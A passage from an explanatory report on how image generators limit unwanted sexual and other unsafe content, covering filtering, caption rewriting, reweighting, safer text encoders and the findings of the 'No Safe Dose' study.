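Here ε(z, c) is again the noise estimate with the prompt, σ is the amount of noise in the latent z, and s sets the strength. The gradient ∇ gives the change to z that would most increase the classifier's probability that the picture is suggestive. Because the software subtracts the estimated noise at each step, adding this term lowers that probability. Unlike safety guidance, classifier guidance doesn't need a word for the unwanted content, so it can work even if the captions never mentioned it.

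With these measures in place, the rate of suggestive images fell to 0.7% on a set of prompts chosen to provoke them. OpenAI doesn't give the early version's rate on those prompts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The 0.7% is also a result for the whole system, so it can't be credited to any one part.

### Filtering and images of women

OpenAI loosened the broad filters partly because they removed too many images of women. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that OpenAI had found this problem while preparing DALL-E 2. It trained one version of an earlier generator, GLIDE, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit content when asked for it. But for the prompt "a ceo", it produced almost only men, while the unfiltered version produced more men than women to a lesser degree.

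The filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests two causes for the difference. The original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the filters may have been biased against harmless pictures of women.

These reductions are too small to explain the CEO result by themselves. If 30% of the CEOs in the data were women, removing 14% of the women and 6% of the men would still leave a group that was 28% women. The filters may have removed a larger share of the women in business pictures, or guidance may have exaggerated the change. OpenAI doesn't say how many images it generated, so chance could also have contributed.

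To correct the imbalance, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each image that remained after filtering then received the weight

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it counts as much in training as four images with a weight of 1. This weighting brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within 1% of their original values.

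Reweighting can only boost images that passed the filter. If a filter removes nearly every woman in a swimsuit, giving more weight to women in office clothes restores the number of women but not the range of clothing. DALL-E 2's filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those images didn't violate OpenAI's policy. A narrower filter would keep more of the acceptable images, but it would also keep more suggestive ones, making their captions more important.

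### Filtering before recaptioning

In the formula for the default, filtering changes the share of nude images, while recaptioning changes how often captions mention nudity or clothing. The two measures can work against each other. Suppose a filter removes 95 of the nude images and none of the clothed ones from the invented training set of 100 nude and 900 clothed images.

| Captions after filtering | Nude images with silent captions | Clothed images with silent captions | Default share of nudity |
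|---|---|---|---|
| Never mention nudity or clothing | 5 | 900 | 0.6% |
| Mention 95% of the nudity and 80% of the clothing | 0.25 | 180 | 0.1% |
| Mention none of the nudity and 80% of the clothing | 5 | 180 | 2.7% |

In the last row, the captioner misses the same images as the filter, perhaps because they are paintings or show only partial nudity. Describing the clothed people then makes the default almost five times as high as it was with captions that mentioned neither nudity nor clothing. The formula is only a rough guide with so few nude images, but a developer could easily check the risk by having people read the captions of images that only just passed the filter, where unlabelled nudity is most likely.

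### Seven datasets with different shares of unsafe images

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured the effect of filtering directly. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter text-to-image model, with a frozen T5-Gemma text encoder, separately on seven datasets that differed in size and share of unsafe images. The 7.94 million original images came from other image generators, including FLUX and Midjourney. LlavaGuard, a model that checks images for unsafe content, flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) in nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence and weapons.

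The researchers made the other datasets by removing the flagged images, repeating them or taking smaller samples. They then generated an image from each of 10,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 1,000 were safe and 9,000 were meant to provoke unsafe images, with 1,000 for each category.

| Training images | Unsafe share in training | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Unsafe outputs, safe prompts | Unsafe outputs, provocative prompts |
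|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| About 8.6 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe outputs, but only for the provocative prompts. Absolute rates differed with three other safety classifiers, but were still lowest with no unsafe training images and higher at 1.2% and 5%. Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality.

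The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The million-image dataset with 9.6% unsafe images contained the same 96,000 unsafe images as the original dataset, but it led to 26.2% unsafe outputs, compared with 20.6% for the original. It didn't repeat any unsafe images, so repetition probably doesn't explain the high rate in the 8.6-million-image dataset.

Nudity and sexual content increased most consistently as the share of unsafe training images rose. Nude images made up 2.7% of all outputs with no unsafe training images and 4.5% with 1.2% unsafe images, then levelled off at 5.1%. Only a tenth of the prompts aimed at nudity, so the rate on those prompts must have been much higher. More than three-quarters of the increase came with the first 1.2% of unsafe images. A filter that cuts the unsafe share from 9.6% to 1.2% would therefore leave most of the extra nudity, and removing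 the remaining unsafe images would have the largest effect.

### Unsafe outputs after filtering

Even with no flagged images in training, 16.6% of the outputs were unsafe. LlavaGuard's mistakes explain little of this, since only 1.0% of the images it passed were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of the four classifiers flagged, the rate fell to 13.6%. Some of that drop could be chance, because it comes from a single training run, and five runs with the ordinary filter had averages between 14.5% and 19.3%.

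Synthetic training images weren't the cause either. A model trained on about 1.5 million filtered photographs from MONET had a higher rate, 23.1%.

The text encoder accounts for part of what remains after filtering. The rate was 14.7% with an ordinary CLIP encoder and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further to move the vectors of unsafe text and images towards safe ones. Friedrich and colleagues describe SafeCLIP's rate as a 42% reduction from T5-Gemma's 16.6%. The comparison with ordinary CLIP is fairer because the two share a design, and it gives a reduction of about 35%.

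They also looked for a single direction in T5-Gemma's vectors that distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones. Removing it didn't lower the rate. They conclude that the image network can probably combine harmless things it has learned into unsafe pictures. For example, a model that generates nudity could have learned about bodies from swimwear and sports photographs.

A safer encoder can have side effects. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, tested whether SafeCLIP could stop image models from writing offensive words inside pictures. SafeCLIP altered harmless words almost as much as offensive ones and lowered image quality more than the other methods they tried. Friedrich and colleagues found no comparable loss of quality, perhaps because they trained the image network with SafeCLIP from the start. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) also reports that many of the pairs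 of safe and unsafe examples in SafeCLIP's training data don't match well.

Later training can undo some of the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 3,100 attractive images, all of which the four classifiers had labeled safe. The rate for the fully filtered model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The others rose by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points, so the filtered model kept some of its advantage. A shorter fine-tuning run raised the rate for the SafeCLIP model from 9.2% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their images more realistic. The published figures combine all the prompts, so it is unclear whether unrequested content also increased.

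### What the low rate on safe prompts implies

About 1% of the images generated from safe prompts were unsafe, regardless of the share of unsafe images in the training data. The training text must therefore have distinguished safe images from unsafe ones well. If it had given the model no way to tell them apart, the datasets with 9.6% unsafe images should have led to about 9.6% unsafe outputs for every kind of prompt.

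Dense captions could be the reason, because much of the training text was synthetic and detailed. But the training images were synthetic too. Each was generated from a prompt, and many of the unsafe ones probably came from prompts that asked for unsafe content. Alt text on the web is usually written after the photograph is taken, so it often matches the image less closely. The safe prompts may also have described subjects, such as food or landscapes, that rarely appear in unsafe images.

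The test isn't sensitive enough to rule out a change in unrequested nudity either. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 safe prompts described people without mentioning clothes, and the nudity rate for those prompts rose from zero to 3%. That would add three unsafe images, but the seven models' totals ranged from 5 to 15.

None of the models was trained on alt text. Gemini wrote the captions even for the MONET photographs. The low rate on safe prompts is therefore consistent with dense captions helping but doesn't show that they help.

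### Newer open models

Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe outputs rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm increased most steeply, while nudity stayed flat.

Better prompt following could explain part of the rise. Nine-tenths of the test prompts aim to provoke unsafe images, so a model that follows prompts more closely should score worse even if its training data is no less safe. Dense captions improve prompt following, so they could worsen this score while reducing unrequested content. The first version of *No Safe Dose* lists prompt following as a possible cause, along with greater capability and realism. The current version omits prompt following but gives no evidence against it.

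This explanation alone doesn't account for the flat rate for nudity, since better prompt following should have increased nudity too. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that developers filter sexual images more than other unsafe content, which could have offset the increase. Model size seems less important. When they tripled the size of their own model, the unsafe rate fell slightly, from 20.6% to 19.7% on the original data.

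Researchers could check how prompt following affects unsafe output by comparing each open model's unsafe rate with its score on a benchmark of harmless prompts, such as GenEval. They could also report the results for safe prompts separately. If only the provocative prompts produced more unsafe images over time, the trend would be weak evidence about how often ordinary users get unsafe images they didn't ask for.

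### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to keep the images fixed, vary the captions and measure nudity or other unwanted content. Brack and colleagues kept the images fixed and varied the captions, but they had removed sexual images, and they measured gender instead. Friedrich and colleagues measured unwanted content but varied the images.

System cards, the reports that companies publish about a model's safety, don't fill this gap. For *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI tested the complete system with prompts designed to produce violations, and it warns that the results don't represent ordinary use. The system card *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes protections for both prompts and images. A test of such a system can't isolate the effect of captions, because refusals and output checks hide much of what the image model would have drawn.

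The experiment wouldn't need a huge budget. Of the photographs that Friedrich and colleagues took from MONET, about 915,000 came from three collections that supply alt text. Researchers could train the same model on these images three times, once with alt text, once with general dense captions, and once with dense captions that always state what people are wearing. Comparable runs by Friedrich and colleagues each took about 20 hours on four GPUs. Because MONET contains little nudity, researchers could instead measure how often the models generate swimwear, underwear and bare chests, using neutral prompts like those proposed earlier for auditing commercial models.

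### Costs and limits of each measure

Filtering needs much less computation than recaptioning. Friedrich and colleagues used about 370 GPU-hours to label 7.94 million images, or 0.17 seconds per image, compared with almost five seconds per image for MONET's four sets of captions. The hardware differed, so the comparison is approximate.

Filters also miss some images, so Aubin and colleagues advise anyone who deploys a model trained on MONET to check its outputs. The safety filter supplied with Stable Diffusion checks outputs, but it flagged only 27% to 46% of the images that Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues generated by prompting models to write offensive words. Anyone who runs an open model can also turn off its output check or skip prompt rewriting. Filtering and recaptioning are harder to undo because they affect the model's weights, although fine-tuning can weaken their effects.

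| Measure | What it changes | What it costs | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training images | How much unwanted content the model learns from | Harmless images, often of women | Missed images, and content the model can combine from harmless parts |
| Recaptioning that states clothing and nudity | Which prompts should lead to nudity | Much more computing than filtering, and probably easier requests for nudity | Bias in a frozen text encoder, and what captions don't describe, such as pose |
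| Rating tags and safety guidance | How the software steers each image | Reliable labels for tags, and some image quality for guidance | Users of open models can leave them out |
| A safer text encoder | How the image network receives the prompt | A decision before training, and possible damage to harmless text | About two-thirds of the unsafe outputs that remain after filtering with ordinary CLIP |
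| Prompt rewriting | Which details the image model receives | Delay, and unwanted changes to the request | The image model's own default |
| Output checks | Which finished images reach the user | False alarms and repeated generation | The model itself, and images the classifier misses |
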